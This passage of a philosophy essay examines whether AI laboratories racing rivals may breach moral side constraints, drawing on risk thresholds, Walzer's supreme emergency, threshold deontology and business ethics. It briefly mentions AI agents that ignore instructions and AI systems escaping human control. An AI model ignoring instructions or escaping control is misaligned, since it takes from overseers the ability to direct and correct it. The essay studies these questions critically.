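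Another explanation is that I owe it to the victim not to kill them, just as I owe a debt to a particular creditor. If I owe Ana a hundred pounds, I can't settle that debt by persuading five other debtors to pay their own creditors. The bystander has the same complaint against the bomber, and the bomber's earlier crime doesn't weaken it. This seems to me closer to what is wrong with the surgeon who kills one patient for the organs. But it doesn't establish how strong the duty is, since I may pay Ana late if I need the money to get a dying man to hospital.

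Frances Kamm, an American philosopher, appeals to the status of everyone involved. If you may kill one person to prevent five murders, then all six are people whom others may kill when doing so would prevent enough murders. If killing the one is forbidden, all six are inviolable. The five who are murdered still have that status, and their murderers wrong them by ignoring it.

Kamm argues that if it were permissible to kill one person to save five, we would all lose the status of being someone whom nobody may kill. But the five might care more about surviving than about having that status. Before anyone knows who will be the one, each of the six has a five-in-six chance of dying if you refuse to kill and a one-in-six chance if you agree, so all of them would have a selfish reason to want you to agree. A critic can also ask why this status matters more than being someone whom others must do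 anything to save. Finally, even if we would be worse off without the status, it doesn't follow that we have it.

The point about odds is weaker in real competition, because the people who suffer are seldom chosen by lot. Everyone knows beforehand that the prisoners will be the ones in the laboratory, and the prisoners never agreed to a lottery.

I do not think any of these replies would persuade someone who is sure that only outcomes matter. But that person has to accept that the surgeon should kill the healthy patient when nobody will find out, which is at least as hard to believe as the paradox. The main uncertainty the replies leave is whether a constraint that holds when breaking it would save five people also holds when breaking it would save five million.

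### Acts that only risk harm

Few disputed acts in technology competition look like murder. Anscombe would distinguish the release of an unsafe system from murder, since she held that carefully bombing a munitions factory is not murder even if the attacker knows that some civilians will die. But she added that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities" makes such a bombing murder. The distinction is therefore a weak defense for a company that skips its safety tests because it would rather not know the results.

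Someone who believes in an absolute prohibition on killing innocent people needs to say how it applies to risk. If it rules out every act that might kill someone, nobody may drive a car, and D'Alessandro points out that virtually every act carries some chance of killing someone. If it rules out only acts that are certain to kill, it will almost never apply. The natural compromise is a threshold above which the chance of killing an innocent person makes an act wrong whatever its benefits, and below which we can weigh the benefits against the risk.

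Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, found a problem with this compromise. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. We do not know whether he is doing it on purpose. If he is, we may shoot him to protect the ten, but if he has no idea what he is doing, he is innocent and the absolute prohibition protects him.

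Suppose the prohibition applies when the chance of killing an innocent person is above 5 per cent. There are two skiers on separate slopes, each threatening a different group of ten, and each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting the first is permissible, because 4 is less than 5, and so is shooting the second. But if the two chances are independent, the probability of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is

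1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 0.0784

or 7.84 per cent, which is over the limit. So we may shoot the first skier and we may shoot the second, but we may not shoot both. This is very odd, as shooting both consists of nothing more than shooting one and then the other.

The same arithmetic applies to technology. If each release of a new system has an independent 4 per cent chance of killing someone, ten releases together have about a 33.5 per cent chance. Five rival laboratories that make one release each have a combined chance of about 18.5 per cent, even though each is below the limit. A company could also get around the rule by dividing a dangerous project into small enough steps.

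Any exact threshold also looks arbitrary, though this worries me less. It is hard to say why a 5.1 per cent chance should make an act wrong when a 4.9 per cent chance does not. But Anscombe thought it absurd to give up on drawing any line because we cannot draw an exact one, and we do know that some gambles with other people's lives are far too dangerous.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, answer the problem of adding up risks by returning to the idea that constraints protect individuals. Each skier has a claim against us, but the pair has no further claim of its own. Neither skier faces more than a 4 per cent chance of dying as an innocent person. The chance that at least one of them does is 7.84 per cent, but no individual can complain of that combined risk, so on their view we may shoot both.

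This deals with the case of the skiers, but it has an uncomfortable result for large populations. Suppose a system gives each of ten million people a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Each person's risk is far below the 5 per cent threshold, yet we should expect 10,000 deaths. A defender can say that those deaths still count heavily as a bad outcome, but that returns us to comparing outcomes, and a company can argue that its rival would kill 20,000. The individual approach also does not help when ten releases endanger the same people, since each person's risk grows with every release.

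We might instead judge whole plans. A company that intends to make ten releases would then have to ask whether all ten together are acceptable, and it could no longer escape the limit by dividing the project up. But it is hard to decide where a plan ends. A city's buses will almost certainly kill someone over fifty years, and it would be absurd to ban buses for that reason. A company's plan also doesn't include what its rivals will do.

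The bus example suggests that it matters who bears a risk and who benefits from it, as well as how large it is. City residents share both the benefits and the danger of the buses, so nobody is simply sacrificed for the rest. A risk is much harder to defend if one group bears it and another profits. AI developers can say that their products will eventually benefit everyone, but a person in a country with no AI industry might fairly ask for a firmer assurance before accepting a share of the danger.

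Consent also affects whether a risk is permissible. A surgeon does no wrong by operating on a patient who has accepted a 4 per cent chance of dying. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy holds that some risks are permissible only with the consent of the person exposed, others are permissible without it, and in at least some cases whoever imposes a risk must compensate anyone who is harmed. An AI company's customers can agree to certain dangers when they sign up. But if the system might help someone start an epidemic, the company would need the agreement of everyone who could catch the disease, which it has no means of getting.

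The kind of risk may also matter. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. When a careful driver kills someone, we look for an explanation, such as a brake failure. When someone points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger and pulls the trigger, a death needs no special explanation, even if the gun has a million chambers. This distinction seems promising for AI. If a company knows that its agents sometimes ignore instructions and releases them anyway, it can hardly call the next incident a freak accident. With a really new system, however, perhaps nobody knows what behaviour is normal.

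More formal theories try to keep the absolute limit and still give sensible advice about risk. In *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022), the agent first discards acts that do too badly in terms of duty, given the probability of a violation, and then chooses the remaining act with the best expected outcome. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that absolutists can answer their critics with expected utility theory, the standard method of weighing outcomes by their probabilities. D'Alessandro concludes that no such theory has yet won wide acceptance or escaped every problem case.

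A strict prohibition gives much less guidance about unsafe releases than about murder. It can rule out extreme cases, such as a release that would probably kill bystanders, but a company can't use it to decide whether a 2 per cent chance of killing them is too high.

### The prisoners and the patients

The prisoners' case raises none of these difficulties. The laboratory would harm them deliberately, with certainty and against their will, and it could not offer them a justification based on anything about them. If side constraints exist at all, one of them forbids this, and a six-month lead over a rival cannot override it.

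The patients' case is harder to classify, and the risk of a leak is the smaller part of the problem. Suppose the records have a 1 per cent chance of leaking, and a leak would seriously harm one patient in every 100,000, for instance through blackmail. Each patient then faces a one-in-ten-million chance of serious harm, and the chance that anyone suffers it is about 1 per cent. Both are well under the 5 per cent limit used for the skiers.

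The loss of confidentiality, on the other hand, is certain, and it happens ten million times. Whether a side constraint forbids it depends on which rights people have and how strong those rights are, and Nozick offers little help here. In *Some Ruminations on Rights*, Thomson complained that readers would expect Nozick to provide a theory of rights, or at least a clear picture of why taxing people to redistribute wealth violates their rights, and that he provides neither. A defender of constraints could say that patients have a right to control what they tell their doctors, but a weaker one than the right not to be experimented on. Most people probably believe this, but it means a large enough benefit might justify taking the records.

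The case assumes that no more acceptable method would work, so even the obvious one, asking the patients, must fail, and the reason it fails matters. If there is no time to ask, the director can at least say that most patients would probably have agreed, and can tell them afterwards what the laboratory did. If there is time but too many of them would refuse, the director would be taking the records from people because they would have said no.

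## The case for an exception in extreme emergencies

Many people who would refuse to kill one person to save five are much less sure when the number is five million. Threshold deontologists, who hold that side constraints can be overridden in extreme cases, think both reactions are sound. They could accept the argument from advantage if losing the race would be harmful enough.

### Constraints with a threshold

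Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, compares two cases. Leona is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one. Janik has discovered nuclear devices that are about to kill everyone from Washington to Boston. He can stop them only by removing a detonator that somebody has placed inside an innocent bystander, who will die as a result. Johnson thinks Leona must not kill the healthy patient but Janik may kill the bystander.

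The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended this kind of view in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), which discusses an Israeli commission that had largely approved the security service's interrogation methods. Moore held that torturing an innocent person is wrong even when it would do more good than harm, but that it can become permissible if the consequences of refusing are horrible enough. He set the threshold very high and expected almost no real interrogation decisions to reach it. Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, quotes a similar summary by another legal philosopher, Heidi Hurd, who writes that when the consequences are extremely grave, "what would otherwise be categorically forbidden becomes morally possible".

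In *Deontology at the Threshold*, Alexander (2000) describes Moore's exception as applying especially to acts that avert horrible consequences, rather than acts that merely make people quite well off. This weakens one part of the case for racing, because even if preventing a massacre might justify harming someone, the higher incomes that AI might bring would do little to justify it.

### Britain in 1940

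The best-known exception of this kind concerns war. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) holds that armies must not deliberately attack civilians except in a supreme emergency. A danger must meet two conditions to qualify as one.

The first condition is imminence. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, takes this to require that the danger be present and real, and so close that leaders have no other way to meet it. The second condition is that the danger must be "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Military defeat alone is not enough, because defeat can mean anything from a small loss of territory to the murder of millions. In a later essay, *Emergency Ethics*, Walzer wrote that a community's survival and its most deeply held values must be at stake.

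Walzer thinks Britain met both conditions for about two years after the fall of France in the summer of 1940. German armies were winning everywhere, and a Nazi victory would have been immeasurably awful. Bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany itself, but they could fly effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that of the planes that attacked their target, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Bombers could hit a city but not a particular factory. From November 1940, Bomber Command told its crews to aim at city centres.

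Walzer calls this decision a wager of a "determinate crime", the killing of innocent people, against the "immeasurable evil" of a Nazi triumph. He thinks that a leader who had looked hard for alternatives and found none had to make the wager, but that it was still a crime and left the leader with dirty hands.

By July 1942, the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, and Churchill said that this had opened other possibilities. The raids continued anyway, up to the destruction of Dresden in 1945, when the war was virtually won. British bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, and by Walzer's account most of the civilians among them died after the emergency had passed. Defenders of the later raids argued that bombing cities would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer holds that this would not justify the raids even if it were true, because the exception only covers averting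 a disaster, not winning sooner or with fewer deaths.

Another reason Walzer rejects the bombing of Hiroshima is that the United States itself would have carried out the alternatives American officials compared it with, an invasion and more fire-bombing. Churchill could at least say that he was trying to prevent a horror threatened by someone else. Walzer thinks the Americans, who had already won, owed Japan an attempt at negotiation first.

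The history of the atomic bomb also shows that work begun in an emergency can continue after the emergency ends. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build the bomb were refugees who feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944, it emerged that German scientists had made little progress. Walzer says this ended the scientists' own supreme emergency, but the programme continued, and political leaders used the bomb against Japan.

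### Where to draw the line

Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If Janik may kill the bystander to save 1,000 people, why not to save 900? And if the threshold is really 2,000, how would anyone find out?

A threshold also has strange results in cases just below it. Suppose Janik may kill a bystander only if doing so saves at least 1,000 people, and 999 are in danger. Janik may not kill the bystander, so the 999 will die. But if Janik drags one more person into the danger zone, the killing becomes permissible and everyone except the bystander survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this case to Alexander. Competitors could exploit the same loophole, since a laboratory that makes a race more dangerous by speeding it up also brings its own conduct closer to the threshold.

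Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, replies that the more stringent obligation wins, however many lives are at stake. When five lives are at stake, the duty not to kill is more stringent than the duty to save. When millions are at stake, the duty to save is more stringent. The threshold is the point where the two duties balance. This answers the complaint that the threshold is unrelated to the rest of the theory, though it does not tell Janik where the threshold is. But we already live with many vague boundaries. Some men are clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald man may have.

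A threshold deontologist can respond to the case of the extra person in the danger zone by refusing to count any danger that the agent created in order to reach the threshold. This seems to be the same idea as the rule that people who start a fight on purpose usually can't plead self-defence.

Alexander also objects that once the total reaches the threshold, the theory treats the victims as "expendable resources". Johnson answers that the constraint still applies even when it is right to act against it. She compares Janik with Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who saves 10,000 lives by giving a million dollars to charity. Claudia can be delighted, but if Janik were, we would worry about his character, because he ought to feel a kind of remorse and perhaps try to make amends. Unlike Walzer, Johnson does not think that Janik has done wrong.

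Remorse may show respect for the bystander, but it doesn't limit how many bystanders Janik may kill. If the threshold is 1,000 and a million people are in danger, may he kill 900,000 to save them? A sensible threshold would apply to each victim, so that he must save another 1,000 people for each person he kills.

### A stricter standard

Primoratz (2010), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, accepts an exception but thinks Walzer's is much too loose. Walzer's descriptions of the danger range from the destruction of morality itself, through the extermination or enslavement of peoples, to the loss of a community's "survival and freedom". Primoratz can't make sense of a threat to morality itself, since even prisoners and guards in Nazi camps kept making moral judgements. He also thinks that a state's loss of independence, however deplorable, cannot justify mass killing.

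He keeps two dangers, the extermination of an entire people and its violent expulsion from its land, and calls them moral disasters. He leaves out enslavement because enslaved people may one day go free.

Primoratz also rejects the wager. He holds that killing civilians can be justified only when there is no other way to avert the disaster, and that the reasons for thinking that it will work and that nothing else will must be "very strong indeed". In his view, the British bombing was not justified at any stage.

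Bellamy, who rejects the exception altogether, offers some evidence for this verdict. German production in July 1944 was more than three times its February 1942 level. Production might have risen even more without the bombing, but so large an increase suggests that bombing was not "the means of victory". Bellamy also argues that Britain's lack of alternatives was partly its own doing. Senior air force officers had favoured attacking cities since 1918. In the early 1930s, Wing Commander John Slessor had proposed attacking enemy supply lines and supporting the army instead, and the American air force used that method with great effect before the Normandy landings. If Slessor's views had prevailed, ministers in 1940 would have had more options.

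A laboratory could trap itself in the same way. If it spends five years preparing to win and no time on verification or negotiation, its director may truthfully report that winning is the only option left.

One objection to Primoratz is that his standard of evidence would make the exception useless. Leaders in a desperate war rarely have very strong reasons to believe that anything will work, so a people facing extermination might have to do nothing. He would reply that taking the victims seriously requires accepting this, because we have no right to gamble with their lives. His reply is more convincing when the chance of success is tiny than when it is, say, 60 per cent.

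Primoratz's treatment of enslavement is easier to question because it depends on the hope of eventual freedom, which a state with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to remove. If automated surveillance and weapons made revolt permanently impossible, enslavement would have the finality that he attributes only to extermination and expulsion. A threshold deontologist could then add permanent enslavement to those two without returning to Walzer's looser standard.

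### Who declares the emergency

The argument so far assumes that leaders can tell a catastrophe from a defeat, which Bellamy doubts. Serbian leaders in the 1990s could have claimed that they had to override the rights of other civilians because losing Bosnia and Kosovo would lead to massacres and expulsions of Serbs. Bellamy does not find this claim plausible, but he thinks Walzer's doctrine lets them make it. The philosopher Stephen Nathanson, whose criticisms Primoratz discusses, notes that many Americans would have called the period after the attacks of 11 September 2001 a supreme emergency, though the danger came nowhere near extermination. Supporters of the attackers probably saw the West as a similar threat.

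C. A. J. Coady objects that Walzer favours states. He sees no good reason to allow the exception to states but deny it to rebel movements, or even to huge corporations on which many people's livelihoods depend. But he thinks the exception persuades us only because it is rare, so he would abolish it rather than extend it.

Sandin raises a related problem about whose survival counts. A small community might be able to save itself only by a measure that kills far more people, scattered across many other communities that would all survive. Walzer's emphasis on the survival of communities seems to allow this, which is hard to accept.

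These objections have reasonable answers. Primoratz's exception applies to peoples, not states, so a stateless people can use it and a company can't. Sandin's case shows that survival shouldn't be the only thing that counts, and the remedy is to count the deaths elsewhere too. On misuse, Primoratz points out that people can misapply any moral rule, and that worries about a slippery slope become less convincing the more harm obeying the rule would do. It would be strange to tell a people facing extermination that they must accept it in case someone else later abuses the precedent. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer's version as "tightly cabined". Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, suggests that Walzer was thinking aloud about what happens when the stakes become too high for ordinary restraints, not proposing to change the laws of war.

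Waldron's reading helps with the problem of misuse. Every government will be tempted to claim an exception written into the law. If the law stays absolute, a leader who breaks it must expect a trial and hope for mercy, which should discourage those who merely fear losing. But it will not discourage leaders who expect a decisive strategic advantage, a victory so complete that nobody could put them on trial.

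### A lead of six months

In the medical-records case, the rival is six months ahead. That makes its lead imminent, but Walzer's first condition requires imminent harm. For the harm to occur, the rival has to finish its system, the system has to be powerful enough to do terrible things, the rival has to use it that way, and everyone else has to fail to prevent it. Even if a company is months from losing first place, a catastrophe could be years away or never happen.

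The director might answer that the last chance to prevent a harm can come long before the harm. If AI systems help to build their successors, a six-month lead could keep growing until nobody can catch up. This is a good objection to measuring imminence by the time left before the harm. A distant danger normally leaves time for other remedies, but if it leaves none, waiting is pointless. The director would still have to show that there will be no later opportunity to negotiate, spend more or build defences.

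Leaders are often too quick to believe they face such an emergency. In the first months of the Second World War, before Germany attacked in the west, Churchill invoked a "supreme emergency" to justify mining neutral Norway's waters and cutting off Germany's supply of Swedish iron ore. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany, which had learned of the plans, invaded Norway the next day and kept its ore supply for the rest of the war. Walzer thinks there was no emergency yet and that Britain overrode Norway's rights in the hope of a quick victory.

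The second condition depends on what a competitor stands to lose:

- **A market.** Losing one costs money and jobs, and may ruin the company. It is not a horrifying danger in Walzer's sense.
- **A war.** Ordinary defeat does not qualify either. The defender must show that the winner would exterminate, expel or permanently enslave people.
- **Human control over AI.** If AI systems escaped control and killed or permanently subjugated humanity, the harm would be at least as bad as any that Walzer or Primoratz had in mind.

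In the case of war, a decisive strategic advantage would give the rival the power to do such things, but that doesn't mean the rival intends to do them. In a 2006 preface about the invasion of Iraq, Walzer similarly argued that when we act militarily, we must respond to the evil that regimes are doing, not the evil they are capable of. There would therefore be a much stronger case for an emergency exception against a rival that is already massacring people than against one that is only authoritarian and ahead in the competition.

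Loss of control can cause harm that nobody intends. Sandin asks whether a supreme emergency requires an enemy. He imagines a deadly flu emerging among farmers who know nothing about it, where the only way to stop a pandemic is to isolate them or force them to take dangerous drugs. He concludes that Walzer's reasoning can extend to such threats because a disease, like an army, can destroy a community, but he doubts that the reasoning is sound in either case.

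Losing control could therefore meet the second condition, but gaining a lead is poorly suited to preventing it. If both competitors' systems might escape, winning only changes which one might escape first. Taking the medical records would help only if the laboratory were much more careful than its rival and used its lead to reduce the danger. If the records only made the laboratory's own system arrive sooner, taking them might increase the danger.

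The victims also differ from those in most discussions of supreme emergency, where, Sandin notes, the people harmed belong to the group that poses the threat. Walzer considers German civilians as innocent as French ones, but admits that deliberately bombing French cities would have been harder to defend. The patients in the medical-records case are more like the French or the Norwegians than the Germans, because they have nothing to do with the rival and may be among the people the laboratory says it is protecting.

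### Counting expected lives

Janik knew that the bombs would go off and that killing the bystander would stop them. Competitors have to act on probabilities, so it matters a great deal how those probabilities count toward a threshold.

Suppose we may kill one person to save 1,000. Some catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of killing a billion people, and killing one innocent person would reduce that chance to 9.9 per cent. The number of lives saved in expectation is

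(0.100 − 0.099) × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000

which is a thousand times the threshold. The killing passes easily. It would still pass if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by only one in a million, because that saves 1,000 lives in expectation. No forecaster could detect a change that small.

A threshold set in expected lives is the consequentialist's expected-outcome test with the victim's life counted a thousand times. It protects the victim strongly when five or fifty lives are at stake, but it permits almost anything when a billion are, and anyone can meet the threshold by describing a larger catastrophe.

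Imagine 1,000 situations like this one, with a killing in each. In 900, there would have been no catastrophe anyway. In 99, the catastrophe happens despite the killing. In one, the killing prevents it. So 999 of the 1,000 victims die for nothing. A consequentialist will say that saving a billion lives still easily justifies a thousand deaths, and that would be a strong reply if the situations really did recur. But humanity will not face a thousand catastrophes of this size, so the average benefit may never occur. In practice, one person would be killed, almost certainly without changing the outcome.

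A threshold deontologist can therefore require more than a large expected benefit. They might require that the catastrophe would probably happen without the act, or that the act would probably stop a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. In the example, the act stops only one in every hundred catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The table shows how each requirement applies, taking "probably" to mean more likely than not, and adds a case in which killing one person would remove the 10 per cent risk completely.

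| Threshold | Janik's bystander | Risk cut from 10% to zero | Risk cut from 10% to 9.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 expected lives saved | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Same, and the catastrophe is probable without the act | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Same, and the act would probably stop a catastrophe that was coming | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

The middle case counts against requiring a probable catastrophe. It would be very hard to tell a billion people that they must live with a 10 per cent chance of death when one killing would certainly remove it. Small risks also add up, as they did with the two skiers, so this requirement could forbid us to remove any of ten separate risks that together made a disaster likely. Requiring that the act would probably work seems better, because it concerns what the victim's death would achieve. Sandin similarly judges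 that it would be morally unacceptable to expose the farmers to great risks to reduce our own very slightly.

Necessity is a separate requirement. A killing that would reduce a risk by a tenth of a percentage point is forbidden if an acceptable alternative, such as paying for better monitoring, would reduce it as much. There is usually more than one way to achieve so small a reduction, and the smaller it is, the harder it is to believe that only killing could achieve it.

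Some people would also require a direct causal link. Janik stops the bombs by removing the detonator, but the laboratory's case depends on four steps. The laboratory's records have to improve its model, the better model has to close the gap, the lead has to last, and the laboratory has to use it well. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole chain has a 24 per cent chance. Directness probably has no moral importance of its own, since a long chain that never failed would be as good as a short one. But a longer chain has more points at which it can fail, and wherever a step depends on someone's decision, persuasion or a bargain might have worked instead.

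A policy that saves many lives in total also doesn't necessarily meet a high threshold. *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required*, a law review article, argues that accepting a threshold does not commit anyone to supporting executions, even if there is solid proof that they deter murders. Similarly, a technology company could claim that moving faster would save thousands of lives a year without ever facing the kind of catastrophe the exception is meant for.

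These extra requirements matter most in the case of the prisoners. On the figures used earlier, the experiments would kill a hundred of them and prevent 500,000 deaths on average. After subtracting 1,000 deaths from side effects, that is 4,990 lives saved for each prisoner killed, well above the threshold of 1,000. A threshold deontologist who looks only at expected lives has to permit the experiments. For one who also asks whether they would probably work, the case is borderline, because drawing level gives the laboratory only an even chance of winning. Primoratz's standard forbids them, since an even chance is far from a very strong reason to think they will avert the disaster.

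## The case that rivals' conduct changes the rules

Competition seems to permit acts that would be wrong outside it. A boxer, for example, may punch an opponent in the ring but not in the car park. To appeal to this idea, a company only has to argue that its rivals already do what it wants to do, and that nobody can compete while keeping rules the others ignore. It doesn't have to claim that a catastrophe is near.

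### Business as poker

Albert Carr defended a bold version of this view in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (Harvard Business Review, 1968). He compared business to poker, where players deceive one another and nobody thinks worse of them for it. Carr thought business likewise has "game ethics, different from the ethics of religion", so we shouldn't judge an executive's bluffs by the standards of private life. In his view, the law sets the rules, and an executive who obeys it acts correctly. Kirkpatrick (2002), in *A Critique of “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, quotes Carr's warning that an executive who never bluffs "is ignoring opportunities permitted under the rules" and bargains at a heavy disadvantage.

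The comparison between business and poker best explains why bluffing is harmless in poker. Every player knows that others may bluff, is allowed to bluff too, and could have declined to play. If business met the same conditions, a laboratory that misled its rivals about its progress would have wronged nobody, so it would have nothing to justify.

But business differs from poker in most of these respects. A teaching outline of the article, *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, points out that people's livelihoods are at stake, that not everyone involved has accepted Carr's rules, and that nobody can really opt out of buying, selling and working. It also distinguishes sharply between surviving in business and succeeding in it. A company that has to bluff to stay open has a better case for bluffing than one that has to bluff to grow faster.

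Kirkpatrick adds that an act can be legal and still wrong. He also suspects that Carr confuses lying with keeping quiet. A buyer needn't reveal the highest price they would pay, because the seller has no right to know it. Some of what Carr calls bluffing may therefore be ordinary secrecy, which private morality already allows. If the seller tries to bully the buyer into revealing the figure, Kirkpatrick would let the buyer lie as a kind of self-defence.

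### Roles and the people outside the game

In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) looks at people whose jobs set them against others, such as lawyers, political candidates and business managers. He concludes that roles ordinarily "cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong.

He imagines two countries. In Badland, people cheat for their own benefit. One sells a worthless painting, another dumps toxic waste near a neighbour's backyard, and a third refuses to repay a loan. In Roland, people do the same things on behalf of clients and take pride in serving them well. The victims in Roland are no better off. The professionals' promises to do these things don't justify them either, since a contract killer makes a promise too.

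Renaming the act doesn't help either. A lawyer who deliberately leads a jury to believe something false is deceiving them, even if the lawyer correctly calls it zealous advocacy.

Applbaum also argues that political opponents may expect slander without consenting to it, and that the rules of politics may permit slander without making it fair. In his example, someone who buys a used car fully expecting the dealer to lie about its defects hasn't agreed to the lie, especially if there is no better way to get a car.

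The buyer at least chose to deal with the dealer, but many of the people a technology race could harm have made no such choice. The patients in the medical-records case did not enter a competition between laboratories, and most have probably never heard of either laboratory. Two competitors may be able to release each other from some ordinary duties, but not from duties they owe to other people.

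Applbaum allows some exceptions. One comes from fair play, the principle that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative practice should carry their share of its burdens. A company that profits from bluffing its rivals has little ground to complain when they bluff back. For people outside the practice, he asks whether one could give each person who bears a burden a reason they would accept if they were reasonable. This is sometimes possible, for instance when following the usual constraint would benefit nobody and leave some people worse off. Applbaum thinks adversarial professions typically fail this test.

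### Healthy and unhealthy competition

The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath is more sympathetic to the comparison with games but insists that a competition needs a purpose. He set out the idea in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), which became a chapter of his book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014).

Competitors in a market, like the countries racing for AGI, face a prisoner's dilemma. Two petrol stations, for example, would both earn more if neither cut its prices. Morality usually helps people escape such dilemmas, but society deliberately keeps the petrol stations in theirs because drivers get cheaper fuel. Heath thinks this public benefit makes it acceptable to take a neighbour's customers. The permission does not extend to competitive tactics that don't serve that purpose.

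He compares two ways to win a race, training harder and taking steroids. Either one puts the same pressure on the other runners to follow. But training usually improves the runners' health and gives spectators a better race, while steroids do serious long-term damage.

In 1994, after Hungary's government had privatised food production, paprika manufacturers there were brightening their product with ground-up old paint, which often contained lead, according to Heath. Honest producers came under pressure to do the same or lose their place in the market. By the time the resulting epidemic of lead poisoning forced officials to order all the paprika in the country off the shelves, many producers could truthfully have said that their competitors were doing it.

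Heath's main rule is that firms must not exploit market failures, such as customers' ignorance or an opportunity to push costs onto other people. He also tells them not to use loopholes that defeat the purpose of a regulation, and to "take the high road" when a competitor cheats. Like Austin, he separates excuses from justifications: a rival's cheating is "at best an excuse" for cheating in return, "never a justification". The honest paprika maker who gives in deserves some sympathy but is still wrong to sell poisonous paprika.

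Heath admits that competitive pressure would probably prevent any corporation from meeting all of this demanding standard in the near term. Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, argue that his approach is either too demanding or not demanding enough in realistic markets, and that even in a perfectly competitive market it fails to rule out significant harms. They seem right about the harms, because economists call a market efficient when nobody can gain without someone else losing, and that can be true while some people are doing terribly. Heath's rules are therefore better for identifying tactics that corrupt a competition than for protecting everyone the competition might hurt.

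### When everyone is doing it

Children often tell their parents that everybody's doing it, and *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991) observes that they do so without success. It is a reply to Ronald Green (1991), who asked in *When Is “Everyone's Doing It” a Moral Justification?* whether the argument ever works for adults. Green thought it sometimes does, and proposed five conditions for deciding when. In outline, they concern:

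1. whether refusing would unavoidably do significant harm to you or to people who depend on you;
2. whether the act would do others too much harm, as violence would if your own life were not in danger;
3. whether joining in would encourage others to behave the same way;
4. whether refusing would discourage them;
5. whether refusing would unavoidably bring serious harm on other people.

The first condition has a long history. Thomas Hobbes held that nobody has to keep the rules when no one else does and keeping them would bring about "his own certain ruin". Green requires only significant harm, but the harm must be unavoidable. A manager meets this condition if every way of escaping the harm would put the firm out of business, but not if the manager could escape it by finding a different supplier.

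Because of the conditions about encouragement, the argument doesn't depend only on what one act causes. Green wants people to ask what would follow if their conduct became a public rule that anyone could rely on. He applies this to a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a murderer offers to spare twenty people if you kill one. If you consider only the harm of refusing, it seems you should accept. Green replies that giving in would invite other murderers to use people in the same way.

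Green calls the fifth condition the "Judenrat condition", after the Jewish councils in areas under German occupation. Their members often argued that cooperating with terrible crimes would prevent the Germans from taking direct control and causing even worse suffering. Green considers the logic valid, but says the councils' predictions were usually wrong. This condition is the closest of his to the argument from advantage, since a company that joins in to keep a worse rival from winning is making the same kind of prediction. The councils' errors are a reason to doubt such predictions, though not to blame the councils, which faced far more pressure than any company does.

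### Scott Alexander's successive rules

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) takes up the question in *What Deontological Bars?* because of a dispute within the AI safety movement. (He is not the legal philosopher Alexander who criticised moral thresholds.) Some people in the movement want to help the least irresponsible AI companies win, and others want to pause or ban the research. The second group worries that the first is breaking a deontological bar by supporting companies that build a potentially world-ending technology. The first group worries that the second is breaking one by using some of the cruder methods of mass politics.

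He begins with the rule against assassinating elected leaders, which almost everyone accepts. A would-be assassin who expects good results is probably mistaken. But even a brilliant forecaster should refrain, because far more people believe they have that skill than actually do, and the only stable arrangement is for all of them to refuse.

One familiar rule is that you should act as if everyone would follow your example. It works well for assassination but fails for disarmament. If every country abolished its military, there would be no more war, so under this rule Ukraine should abolish its own. That would be disastrous while other countries keep theirs.

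He next considers a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. Under this rule, it would be wrong to raise the first army in a world without armies, but Ukraine may keep its army because there is no working norm against armies. Assassination stays forbidden because it is rare and the authorities punish it.

Scott Alexander recognizes that people who want to break a norm will be eager to announce that it has stopped working. He doesn't think the several recent attempts to kill President Trump justify retaliation, but he can imagine a paranoid person who would think so. He suspects that only common sense can settle when a norm has failed. *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs*, a reply to his essay, would take the actor's beliefs into account. That is fair to someone who makes an honest mistake, but it could be dangerous among secretive competitors.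 Two laboratories might each drop a precaution because they wrongly believed the other already had, and the norm would collapse without either knowingly breaking it first.

He abandons this rule after considering another case, in which he could exaggerate a very effective charity's benefits on his blog so that readers give more. Nobody could seriously claim that there is a working norm against mild misinformation online, so he wouldn't be the first to break one, but exaggerating still seems wrong.

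His final rule forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, except where the norm has failed in such a way that you would be "playing cooperate while your enemy plays defect". Ukraine qualifies for the exception because, if it disarmed, its enemies would keep their armies and exploit its weakness. The blogger doesn't qualify, since other bloggers' exaggerations aren't aimed at him and he won't automatically lose if he stays honest.

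Suppose a blogger learns that he has 10 per cent fewer subscribers because less honest bloggers are drawing readers away. He thinks this loss is too small to justify lying, but he cannot say how large a loss would justify it, or whether any would. Threshold deontology has the same problem of arbitrariness in setting how many lives must be at stake before an otherwise wrong act becomes permissible.

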